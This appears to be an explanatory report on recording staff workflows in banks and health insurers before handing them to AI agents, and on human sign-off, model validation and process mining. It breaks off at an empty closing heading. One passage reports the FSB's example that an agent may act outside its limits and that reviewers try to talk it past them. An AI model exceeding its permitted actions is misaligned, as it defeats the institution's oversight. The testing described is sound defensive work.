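# Documenting work for AI agents and keeping human sign-off in banks and health care

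## The work being handed over and the two kinds of approval

Banks and health care organisations have begun to give clerical and investigative work to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out several steps in a row and act through other software. Staff have long done this work under written procedures. They check documents, compare them with criteria, fill in records and draft decisions, and at certain points a person has to approve the result before it takes effect. An organisation that wants an agent to take over part of such a job has to find out how its staff do it now, which of their approvals the law requires, and which it can move or drop.

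It is hard to say how far the handover has gone. Alexander and Xiao (2026) point out in *An agentic bank?* that banking has no clear definition of agentic AI, and they advise caution about claims of adoption. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, nevertheless issued final guidance on AI in October 2026. The FSB had strengthened its recommendations on agents since the June draft, partly because financial institutions were showing more interest in agents, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

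### Workflows, procedures and agents

A workflow is the sequence of steps, decisions and handovers used to complete a piece of work. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is the organisation's written instructions for carrying out a workflow. The workflow and the SOP can come to differ, since staff add checks that nobody wrote down and skip steps that have lost their purpose.

Firms have automated parts of this work for years with robotic process automation, in which a program repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. For example, a program might open each new application, copy the company's registration number, paste it into a registry's search page and save the result. If the registry moves its search box, or an applicant sends a scanned letter instead of the form, the program stops or copies the wrong thing, because nobody programmed it to handle that case.

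An AI agent works in a loop. It starts with a goal, some instructions and a list of tools, such as the registry search and the bank's case system. The language model produces a next step, usually a call to one of the tools. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which produces another step. The loop ends when the agent finishes the output or escalates the case, meaning that it passes the case to a person. Such a system can handle a scanned letter without much difficulty, but nobody has fixed its steps in advance, so two similar applications may go through different ones.

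The FSB's June 2026 consultation paper gives the example of a financial institution that assigns an agent a short, well-defined set of operational tasks. Because a language model supplies the steps, some randomness remains, and the agent could duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or try to act outside its limits. The institution bars it from financial transactions until reviewers have tested it further, including by trying to talk it past those limits. Staff also check a sample of its activity.

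People who sell or manage agents often compare them to junior colleagues. Peter Piatetsky runs Castellum.ai, whose agents investigate sanctions and money-laundering alerts. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, he recommends managing an agent much like a human employee. A guideline in the FSB's draft similarly advised institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune reports that the board removed this guideline from the final text and instead told firms to recognise that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's and that an agent may interpret a preset goal in unexpected ways.

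That change matters for anyone who plans to hand an existing SOP to an agent, because a procedure written for staff leaves gaps that a trained person is expected to fill sensibly. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former chief operating officer at Bank of America, told American Banker about an analysis of 5,000 banking processes, which found that most needed a complete redesign before an agent could do part of the work. This is one consultant's count, and the method isn't explained, so the proportion deserves less weight than the observation that dividing an old process between staff and an agent rarely works.

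### A bank checks a new business customer

Suppose a small importing company applies for a business account. Before the bank opens it, staff carry out a set of checks that the industry calls "know your customer":

1. Staff establish the company's identity. They collect its name, address and registration number and compare them with the company registry and the documents it has sent.
2. They find out who owns and controls it. If a holding company owns the importer, they follow the chain until they reach actual people, and then verify those people's identities too.
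3. They screen the company, its owners and its directors against sanctions lists, the government lists of people and organisations with which the bank may not deal. Software produces possible matches, and an analyst works out whether each is the listed person or somebody with a similar name.
4. They give the customer a risk rating, based on its line of business, the countries it trades with, its ownership and the payments it expects to make. A high rating leads to deeper checks.
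5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the account, asks for more information or refuses, and records the reasons.

Patil, Bid and Basu (2026), in *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, describe customer onboarding today as a sequence of siloed checks and expect banks to replace it with "orchestrator" agents that coordinate the checks. All three work for IBM, which sells AI software to banks, so they have an interest in this forecast. An agent can pull the registry extract, trace the holding company, sort the name matches and draft a rating with its reasons, so these tasks would go first, leaving the decision to accept the customer. Castellum.ai divides a related task the same way. American Banker reports that the company's agents do the research for a suspicious activity report, which a bank sends to the authorities when it suspects a crime, and write the first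 draft, but do not file it.

### A health insurer decides on a treatment request

The health care example is prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. For instance, a surgeon may want to operate on a patient's knee, but the patient's plan covers the operation only if the insurer agrees beforehand.

1. The surgeon's office sends a request with the diagnosis, the proposed procedure and the relevant medical records.
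2. The insurer's staff confirm that the plan covers the patient and find the coverage criteria for the operation. These are written conditions, for instance that the patient has already tried several weeks of physiotherapy. Staff then look for evidence of each condition in the records.
3. The insurer approves the request, asks for missing records, or makes an adverse determination, which is a decision to deny, reduce or delay cover. At many insurers a nurse may approve a request but passes a likely denial to a physician.
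4. The insurer sends notice to the patient and the surgeon. A notice of denial gives the reasons and explains how to appeal.

Agents can help prepare a request or help decide it. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* that the insurer Humana and Ochsner, a Louisiana-based health system, are piloting AI inside Ochsner's medical records system that largely automates the request, and that Humana is already talking to other interested health systems. Mistakes in deciding a request can do more harm than mistakes in preparing one, because a wrong denial can keep the patient from having the operation, while a badly prepared request wastes some of the surgeon's office's time.

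Denial rates also vary widely among insurers. They ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, described in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). The analysis uses data that the federal agency in charge of Medicare forced insurers to release. Insurers review different treatments and cover different patients, so the rates do not show which insurers deny wrongly. However, they suggest that an agent trained or instructed on one insurer's past decisions would pick up that insurer's habits.

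The main danger for the bank is a wrong approval, which can let a sanctioned owner into the financial system, but the patient with the bad knee is harmed by a wrong denial. A rule such as "a person approves every final decision" treats approvals and denials alike, so reviewers may spend most of their time on the harmless answers.

### Approving the system and signing off its output

"Approval" can mean two separate acts in these firms, and discussions of human oversight often run them together.

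One kind of approval comes before anyone uses the system. The organisation decides whether a particular agent, with particular instructions and tools, is fit for a defined job. In banks this decision rests on validation, a test by people independent of the builders. It is part of model risk management, the bank's system for testing, approving, monitoring and limiting the models it relies on (US bank agencies issued new guidance on it in 2026). The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing method. Tests showed that the model did not do so consistently, and that its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. The bank postponed the model and kept the existing method.

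The other act is sign-off, a named person's recorded approval, and an output or action does not take effect without it. Each customer or patient requires a separate sign-off. In another of the FSB's examples, an insurance company adopts a language model to help staff with incoming claims. The vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model produces its outputs. The insurer therefore gives the model to only some of its claims staff at first, requires a qualified person to oversee each output before anyone uses it, and does not let the model's text go straight to customers.

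Neither kind of approval can replace the other. Validation measures how often an agent makes mistakes on a set of test cases. If the bank's agent traces ownership correctly in 98 of 100 test files, that may be good enough to approve the system, but the agent may still get the importer's file wrong. A reviewer checking that file can catch the mistake, but would struggle to notice that the agent has been rating a whole class of companies too low, because the reviewer sees only one file at a time.

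In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews and approves every output before it is used or an action is taken. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. In a human-on-the-loop system, a person monitors the system as it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The FSB's example is a chatbot that answers routine questions by itself and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. The practical ability to intervene is harder to provide than the authority, because a supervisor watching a dashboard can stop further denial letters but cannot recall one that a patient has already read.

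Many arrangements fall between the two. The FSB's draft describes firms that let an agent run but require approval at checkpoints, for high-risk actions or for steps outside the scope people first set. According to The Express Tribune, the final guidance says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB consider human sign-off on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before the technology arrived. A firm could accept this argument and keep all its existing approvals, as long as it didn't rely on them alone. The argument does shift attention to the quality of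 the review. The FSB calls oversight meaningful only when the people who exercise it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An approver with four hundred files in the queue may have the authority but little ability or incentive.

### Why regulated firms have approvals at all

The simplest reason for a second check is that people misread registry extracts and overlook pages of medical records, and the check catches some of these mistakes. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Cao (2026) makes a similar point about agents in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*. An agent's capability is only part of the decision, in Cao's view, and a bank also has to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

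Separation of duties predates software and has more to do with fraud. Under a maker-checker control, one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Bankers also call this a four-eyes check, or a six-eyes check when three people take part.

Deciding whether a patient needs a knee operation is partly a clinical judgement, and US states license individual physicians and nurses to make such judgements. If the law reserves a decision for a licensed clinician, a licensed clinician has to make it, however accurate the agent is.

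The last reason is accountability. A regulator, a court or an angry customer wants a person who can explain the decision and bear the consequences of a bad one. An employer can dismiss that person and a licensing board can end their career, but these penalties don't work on an agent.

An agent can serve some of these purposes without serving the others. One bank that Chabria advises was considering agents for its four-eyes checks, according to American Banker. This could improve error control, since software does not get tired. It would keep duties separate only if the person who prepares the payment cannot also change the agent's instructions. It would add no accountability. A firm that wants to replace an approver has to know which of these purposes the approver served, but the SOP seldom records this.

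### Statute, binding rule, guidance and company policy

Approvals also differ in where they come from, and so in who can change them. There are four levels of force.

| Level | Who makes it | What happens if a firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | The firm breaks the law and faces the penalties the law provides |
| Binding rule | An agency, under powers that a statute gives it | The firm breaks the law, as with a statute |
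| Supervisory guidance | An agency, as a statement of its views | No breach of law in itself, though examiners may question the practice |
| Company policy | The firm | Internal consequences, and awkward questions if an examiner finds that the firm ignores its own controls |

The line between binding rules and guidance causes the most confusion, because the same agencies write both. A notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, explains that regulations have the "force and effect of law". Guidance does not, as five federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions confirmed in a joint statement in 2018. According to the CFPB's *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, the agencies do not take enforcement action on the basis of guidance, which outlines their expectations and priorities. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation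 later turned the statement into a regulation, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, and the Federal Reserve's version is in the federal code as *Use of supervisory guidance*. These regulations legally bind the regulators to the principle that guidance does not bind banks.

In practice, a bank rarely treats guidance as optional. Federal statute lets the agencies act against unsafe or unsound practices, and a bank that departs from the guidance has to be ready to show an examiner that its alternative is sound. The FSB's documents have even less formal force, since the board has no legal power over any bank and relies on national authorities to adopt its recommendations.

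Insurers face the same four levels, but more bodies write the rules. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers both federal and state protections, and some states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI. The rules for the knee operation can therefore depend on where the patient lives and what kind of plan pays.

Much of the sign-off that staff describe as required is company policy. For example, two-person approval of large payments is nearly universal, but US banking rules mostly call for adequate internal controls and leave the bank to design them. The FSB lists dual authorisation above a certain value as one of the steps that institutions take with agents. The bank chose the threshold and the number of approvers and can change both, though employees may well believe that a regulator insists on two-person approval. The compliance manager's approval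 of the importer's account may also be company policy, or a regulation may require it for that type of customer. The job title and the wording of the SOP don't show which, so someone has to ask for the citation. If nobody can produce one, the approval is probably the bank's own policy.

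## Recording how a process is actually carried out

An SOP describes a job as its author pictured it, perhaps years ago. An analyst who has opened accounts for a decade has probably dropped some of its steps and added a few checks. A bank might give the SOP unchanged to an agent that checks new business customers, since it already reads like a set of instructions, but the agent would then carry out the steps the analyst dropped and miss the checks the analyst added.

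### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", the job described in the SOP, from "work as done", the job staff actually do. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory takes the distinction from safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who uses "work as imagined" to mean what designers, managers and regulators believe happens or should happen. Work as done includes what people do when a patient's condition is unusually complicated, equipment is missing or time is short.

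Actual practice can differ widely from the written procedure. In many hospitals, nurses are supposed to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it, to prevent medication errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports that observers followed 272 nurses in four hospitals and saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 medication administrations (62.7%). Compliance with the protocol for two-person checks is also low, a finding that van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues take as their starting point in *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration*.

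Nurses on a busy ward have more reasons to improvise than analysts at a desk, so bank staff probably improvise less often, but the general cause is the same. Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work* argues that nobody can prescribe every aspect of a job unless it is extremely simple, and that procedures tend to assume more staff, more time and better equipment than people have.

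A departure from the SOP may be an improvement. Suppose a bank's SOP requires a certified paper copy of a company's registration, but the registry has since put its records online, and analysts now check those records, which are more current than the copy. Suppose also that one analyst skips the second sanctions search on Friday afternoons. Both practices depart from the SOP, and whoever documents the process has to find out which one the agent should copy.

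### Documents, interviews and observation

Reading existing documents takes the least effort. The SOP gives the intended order of steps, the names of the systems and the official controls. Closed case files show what staff accepted as evidence, how they worded refusals and which unusual cases came up. A newcomer can learn a good deal by spending a week reading forty files, including refused and escalated ones. However, files contain conclusions more often than reasons. If an analyst phoned the importer's accountant and was satisfied, the file may contain only the word "verified".

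Comparing written procedures with the actual work can reveal departures that interviews miss, because people cannot report a departure they haven't noticed. *Mind the gap* made this comparison in community pharmacies by breaking the dispensing of a medicine down into tasks and sub-tasks and checking them against the standard operating procedures (SOPs). It found several ways in which pharmacists depart from the SOPs and called for the people who write them to work more closely with those who carry them out. It left open whether pharmacists recognise the safety implications of these gaps.

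Goldman Sachs used interviews and observation when it built agents for client onboarding and trade accounting. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that engineers from the bank and from Anthropic, whose Claude model runs the agents, spent time with the bank's specialists to see how they used their computers, how the processes worked in practice and where the bottlenecks were. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, said that rules-based software already handles most such work and that people deal with the exceptions. For example, if an applicant co-owns a company with a spouse, the bank has to run a separate check on the spouse. Argenti described many "micro decisions" of this kind, which an engineer is more likely to learn about by watching an analyst work than by reading a flowchart.

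Observation takes a lot of time. In health care, an observer doing a time-motion study follows a clinician and writes down when each task starts and stops. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) describes such studies as costly and hard to scale. Its own study covered 101 visits to nine physicians. At that scale an observer would probably miss anything that happens once in five hundred cases, and people who know they are being watched may follow the SOP more closely than usual.

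### Drawing out what experts forget to mention

When experienced people explain their work, they also leave out things they no longer think about. Cognitive task analysis is a structured interview that draws out the cues experts notice and the judgements they make. The interviewer goes through the job step by step, using set prompts for each step. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* includes prompts for missing information, examples of the step done well and badly, errors the expert has made or seen, and the skills the step requires.

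*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts omit. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared the lessons with a full list of steps drawn up with other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, the average expert described 20 of 46 steps unaided and 31 after prompting. About a third of the steps were still missing, which is a good reason to interview more than one person.

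The exact percentages don't mean much because they come from three experts and one operation, but other work on surgeons is consistent with the general finding. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* found that, for inserting a shunt into a leg artery, cognitive task analysis gave an account about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided recall. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, the method produced 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies, among other items, from nine experts who were shown video clips of heart bypass operations.

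A bank analyst who sorts sanctions matches also makes decisions, and might leave out just as many when describing the work. The SOP may tell the analyst to compare name, date of birth and nationality. When going through the last ten matches one by one, the analyst might add three facts that an agent needs more than that instruction: the list often gives only a year of birth, a shared birthplace counts for more than a shared nationality, and for names from certain alphabets a different spelling is not evidence against a match.

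The method takes a lot of work. The surgical framework recommends interviewing typically more than 15 experts over three to six months. A firm could reasonably do much less, and only for the steps that depend on judgement, such as name matching or deciding whether a patient's notes show enough physiotherapy. Interviews of any kind also give a poor idea of how often a problem occurs, because an expert can describe a pitfall without knowing whether it comes up every week or has come up only once.

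### Reconstructing the process from an event log

Frequencies can come from the event logs kept by software that staff already use. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that each entry in an event log gives at least a case number, an activity and a time, and that all the entries for one case, in order, form a trace. Process mining is the analysis of these logs, and *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes its two main uses. In process discovery, an algorithm works out a map of the process from the traces. In conformance checking, an algorithm compares each trace with a reference model, such as the written order of steps, and reports the differences.

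Take an invented log of 100 checks on new business customers, with four activities:

- A: verify the company's identity
- B: trace who owns it
- C: screen the names against sanctions lists
- D: rate the risk and decide

The SOP prescribes A-B-C-D. In the log, 62 cases run A-B-C-D, 25 run A-C-D, and 13 run A-B-C-B-C-D. Analysts usually start by counting how often each activity directly follows another.

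| From – to | Calculation | Count | In the written order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 62 + 13 | 75 | Yes |
| A – C | 25 | 25 | No, staff skipped the ownership step |
| B – C | 62 + (2 × 13) | 88 | Yes |
| C – B | 13 | 13 | No, staff went back to the ownership step |
| C – D | 62 + 25 + 13 | 100 | Yes |

B – C is counted twice in each of the 13 longer cases because staff traced and screened twice. The counts total 301, and 263 of them (87%) follow the written order, but only 62% of the cases follow it from start to finish. A manager will think better of the SOP after seeing the 87% figure than after seeing the 62% figure.

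Drawn as boxes and arrows, these counts make a directly-follows graph, the standard picture in process-mining software. The graph loses information because different logs can produce the same counts. If 75 cases had run A-B-C-D, 12 had run A-C-D and 13 had run A-C-B-C-D, all five counts would be the same. But staff would then have failed to trace the owners of only 12 customers, rather than the 25 in the real log. Anyone who wants to know how many customers missed a step has to go back to the traces.

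The traces don't show why the step is missing. Some of the 25 may be businesses that one person owns outright, with no chain of companies to follow. In other cases, the analyst may have forgotten the step or been in a hurry, or may have traced the owners on paper or by email without opening the ownership screen, leaving no log entry. An agent should copy the sensible exceptions but do the step in all other cases, including those where the analyst did the work without logging it.

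Extra data on each case narrows this down. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) used a real log from a Dutch financial institution, with 13,087 applications for loans and overdrafts and 262,200 events. The log also included the amount each customer requested, so the researchers could see that the institution accepted larger requests more often, including almost half of those for 10,000 or more. A field for customer type would likewise show which kinds of customer the 25 skips involved. If 20 involved single-owner businesses, someone could read the other five files and ask the analysts about them in an afternoon.

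### What health care logs show and miss

Yardley, Davis and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty with real patients in *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways*, a study of England's public talking-therapy service. The service follows "stepped care", in which people with milder problems start with a light treatment such as guided self-help and move up to more intensive therapy if they need it. The researchers built directly-follows graphs from the records of two sites and found that only 3.3% of 45,401 patients at one site and 4.2% of 12,590 at the other moved up. Among the most common routes, more than five times as many patients went straight to intensive treatment as moved up from a lighter one.

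A low figure doesn't by itself show that staff abandoned the model or did anything wrong, because the official guidance sends people with more severe conditions directly to the higher step and many patients drop out early. An agent that booked every patient into self-help first, because the service is called "stepped", would give many of them the wrong treatment.

Yardley and colleagues also had to repair and simplify the data. Staff typed in the time stamps by hand, and these did not always match the order of events. The raw log varied so much from patient to patient that the researchers merged some stages and left out others before drawing the map. A process map therefore reflects decisions by whoever prepared the log, and a firm should ask for a list of those decisions.

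US hospitals have a more detailed source in the audit logs of their electronic health records. The federal health privacy law HIPAA requires these logs for security, and each click that displays or changes patient data records the action, time, patient and user, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) found 102 studies based on such logs from a period of two and a half years.

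Yan and colleagues compared audit logs with their observers' notes and found that the times differed by less than 0.8 minutes, which is close enough for most purposes. But the logs had no entry for some steps, such as the physician walking into the room and talking to the patient before logging in. Although the study was meant to replace observers, the researchers still needed the observations to estimate these gaps, which they called "black holes."

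Other gaps matter more to an agent. *Inefficient Processes and Associated Factors in Primary Care Nursing* describes clinics where staff wrote notes on paper during the visit and typed them in afterwards. At one clinic, physicians read and added to the paper notes before they reached the record. The log would show one person entering finished notes, but not that a physician had contributed to them. Entries can also lack a case number. The anaesthesia researchers found that identifiers for individual encounters were not reliably present, so they matched clicks by patient and excluded people with several encounters in a month. An insurer would have similar trouble if the knee patient had requests for a scan and the operation open in the same week.

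### Recording screens and clicks

Screen recording captures the work done between log entries. Software saves every mouse movement and keystroke along with screenshots, and a language model turns this recording into a list of steps.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers to carry out 16 office tasks, three people per task, and recorded them. The recordings averaged 5,831 raw actions each. Merging runs of keystrokes and scrolling reduced this to 981, still too many to read. Software then split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model joined neighbouring pieces that served the same goal and named the resulting steps. For example, widening columns, bolding the headings and adding borders became one step, applying formatting to the sheet.

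The researchers had a language model check the result, which a model had also produced. It rated the actions as fitting the named goal in 93% of steps, and 84% of steps as clearly distinct from their neighbours. The researchers also checked the steps by hand and found substantial agreement. Somebody still has to edit the list, because about one step in six was redundant or not clearly separate from the next.

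In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could write usable SOPs from such recordings, using 30 tasks on websites. With only a short description of the task, GPT-4 wrote SOPs that a person could follow to the end in 60% of cases. Adding screenshots raised this to 90%, and adding a list of clicks and keystrokes raised it to 93%. Wrong steps fell from 3.6 per SOP to 0.6. GPT-4 is old now, and newer models would probably do better.

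The bigger doubt is whether the recordings show how people actually work, since researchers usually record clean demonstrations. *WONDERBREAD* (2024), a benchmark built on such recordings, instructed people to simulate experts and start over after any mistake. A recording made that way shows the ideal path but omits the recoveries, repeat checks and unusual cases that the firm most needs to document. Recording an analyst's ordinary week would capture all of these, but also personal activity such as ordering lunch or checking a bank balance.

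Even a perfect recording doesn't capture the reasons for each action. If an analyst looks at a registry page for forty seconds and then clicks "refer", the recording shows only the page and the click. *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) has the user fill this gap. Its software records an expert's demonstration and drafts the instructions, and the user then adds domain knowledge and the details that vary from case to case before the agent runs. The user still has to know what to add, so the interview problem remains, though it is smaller.

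The attraction of recording work automatically is speed. A hospital that Wornow and colleagues studied spent about 18 months building a conventional bot for its billing department, partly because each workflow had to be mapped by hand and coded as actions that were "always true". The bot handled two narrow workflows for one insurer and saved about a fifth of one person's time. Vendors now offer to do the mapping automatically. According to FF News, one vendor, Skan AI, tracks how bank employees use systems ranging from mainframes to web applications and turns this into data for training agents.

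### Staff consent and the privacy of customers and patients

Recording staff at work can provoke protests and expose private data, as happened at Meta in 2026. In April the company began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for training AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). Employees could not opt out at first, but won a limited right to do so after protests, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. In June an engineer warned that anyone inside the company could open the databases of captured data. Reuters reported that the exposed material included private conversations and data on people's performance. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, and paused the programme while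 it investigated.

If an insurer had made Meta's mistake, the screenshots would have contained the medical records of patients who had no say in the recording. The *WONDERBREAD* instructions required hiding personal details before recording, which is easy in a staged demonstration but much harder in live work, where names and diagnoses appear on nearly every screen. A staged session with invented customers avoids most of the problem but again records only the clean path. Perhaps the best compromise is to record a few volunteers for a few days, only in the relevant applications, and delete the recordings once someone has written up the steps.

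The vendor needs checking as well. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation by three universities, which found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs have passed workers' names, email addresses and other details to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

Consent also affects the quality of the record. Bussewitz describes managers who tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments and then told the pharmacist to spend less time with patients. Staff who expect similar treatment will follow the SOP exactly while the software is running, and the firm will record work as imagined. A written promise not to use the material for discipline or performance reviews would help if staff believe it.

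Event logs contain no pictures, but removing the names before giving a log to a consultant may not be enough to keep its cases anonymous. Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, examined publicly available logs and concluded that an outsider could potentially re-identify up to all the cases in a log. The combination of steps and times is often unique. In the invented log, 13 customers share the path A-B-C-B-C-D, so the path alone doesn't identify any of them. But someone who knows when the importer applied could use the exact times to find its row and learn that the bank took a second look at its owners.

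Banks also have a commercial worry, because they compete partly on how they judge their customers. Banks and other companies fear that sharing such knowledge with AI developers could help train future competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). A bank that lets a developer's engineers sit beside its analysts would want to agree beforehand on what information the engineers may take away.

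### What the finished record contains

The finished process record should let someone who has never done the job understand how staff do it now. For the importer's application, it might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company submits a complete application |
| Inputs | Application form, registry extract, ownership documents, sanctions lists |
| Steps | Verify, trace owners, screen, rate, decide, with the job title of whoever does each |
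| Decision rules | A different year of birth and a different birthplace together clear a name match |
| Exceptions | With a single owner there is no chain to trace. If screening turns up a new owner, go back and trace again |
| Systems | Case system, company registry and screening software, with who may read and who may change each |
| Owner | The head of business onboarding, who answers for the process and agrees changes to the record |
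| Existing controls | The compliance manager approves high-risk customers. Analysts also compare the address with past refusals, which is not in the SOP |

Beside each rule and exception, the record should give its source and how often it applies. A rule reported by two analysts and a rule found in 25 of 100 logged cases deserve different amounts of trust. If two analysts do the job differently, the record should include both versions until the owner picks one, because a blend of the two would be a procedure nobody has tried.

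The agent's duties belong in a separate document from the record of people's work. In ProSight's *Why AI Agents Need Job Descriptions*, consultant Lindsay Soergel recommends that banks write a job description for each agent, setting out its scope of authority, its permitted actions, when it must escalate and what it is accountable for. A bank would struggle to write one before it has the record, because it wouldn't know which exceptions the agent will meet.

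The row for existing controls is the hardest to complete, because staff may not think of everything they check as a control. Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* gives a hypothetical example of a bank that replaces a manual process with an agent and drops a compliance review. The reviewers had routinely caught data errors in a feed of rules from an outside supplier, and the new process has no equivalent check. The agent works as designed, but nobody finds the errors until much later, after many have gone through. Deloitte calls such a review "load-bearing". The firm also sells advice on this problem, but low compliance with written procedures in hospitals makes it plausible that staff also do useful things no procedure mentions.

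One way to find these controls is to ask everyone who receives work from others what they have sent back in the past month, and why. The invented log may show one such control. In 13 cases, staff went back from screening to ownership, probably because the analyst checking names noticed an owner that the first search had missed. The SOP has no step for going back, so an agent built from it would trace the owners once, screen the names it had found and go on to the decision. In those 13 cases, it might never screen the missing owner.

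## Model risk rules and the approval of an agent before a bank uses it

Once a bank has recorded how its analysts check new business customers, it can build an agent to take over part of the work. The bank then has to decide whether the agent is fit to use. Banks have long made such decisions through model risk management, a procedure they developed for credit scores, trading models and other statistical tools. US regulators rewrote their guidance on it in April 2026 and left out AI agents, so a bank that wants to apply the procedure to an agent has to work out for itself which parts still fit.

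### From inventory to re-approval

Model risk is the potential for financial harm when people base decisions on a model's output. The model may be wrong, or staff may use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies, describes common practices and leaves each bank to arrange them. Suppose a bank has a statistical model that gives each new business customer a risk rating from 1 to 5. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

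1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, its owner and its known limits. The inventory also helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same assumption or the same data, because one error could then affect all of them.
2. It rates the model's risk. A model matters more if large parts of the business depend on its output, or if the bank needs it to meet a legal requirement. Complexity and poor data add to the risk. If a model hardly matters, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.
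3. The developers document the design, data, assumptions and tests, so that the work can continue if they leave.
4. Validators test the model. They examine whether its design makes sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, which is outcomes analysis.
5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the model, rejects it or limits its use. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, but should then limit its use or watch it more closely.
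6. Staff monitor the model, since customers, products and markets change.
7. After a significant change to the model or its use, the bank repeats whichever steps the change affects and approves the model again.

All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, a critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. The experts need enough knowledge to find the faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing to get the bank to act on them. For example, a junior validator might find that the rating model is too lenient with companies owned through trusts, only for the head of business banking to file the report and carry on. The bank would not have effective challenge in that case, because the validator had the knowledge and independence but lacked the standing to get the model changed.

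The guidance's standard for validation is rigour and effectiveness, regardless of how the bank is organised. A small bank can therefore ask a capable person from another department to do the validation. A developer who validates their own work would find it much harder to meet that standard.

### SR 11-7 and its replacement

The procedure took its present form in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the later changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the agencies added a statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced the 2011 text with new guidance.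 The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew the 2021 statement, the one closest to the checks on our importing company.

The new guidance is less demanding for banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in total assets, though smaller banks that have many complex models or do unusual business may also need it. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model each year.

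The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means the findings examiners record when they want a bank to correct something. The agencies had already made this promise about supervisory guidance in general in their 2021 regulations on the role of guidance, which SR 26-2 cites in a footnote. According to the same footnote, the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that never tested its rating model could avoid criticism for ignoring the guidance and still face action because the model missed hundreds of risky customers.

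The lighter approach to supervision has opponents. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned these policies could hinder oversight as AI-related risks grow.

### What the guidance leaves out

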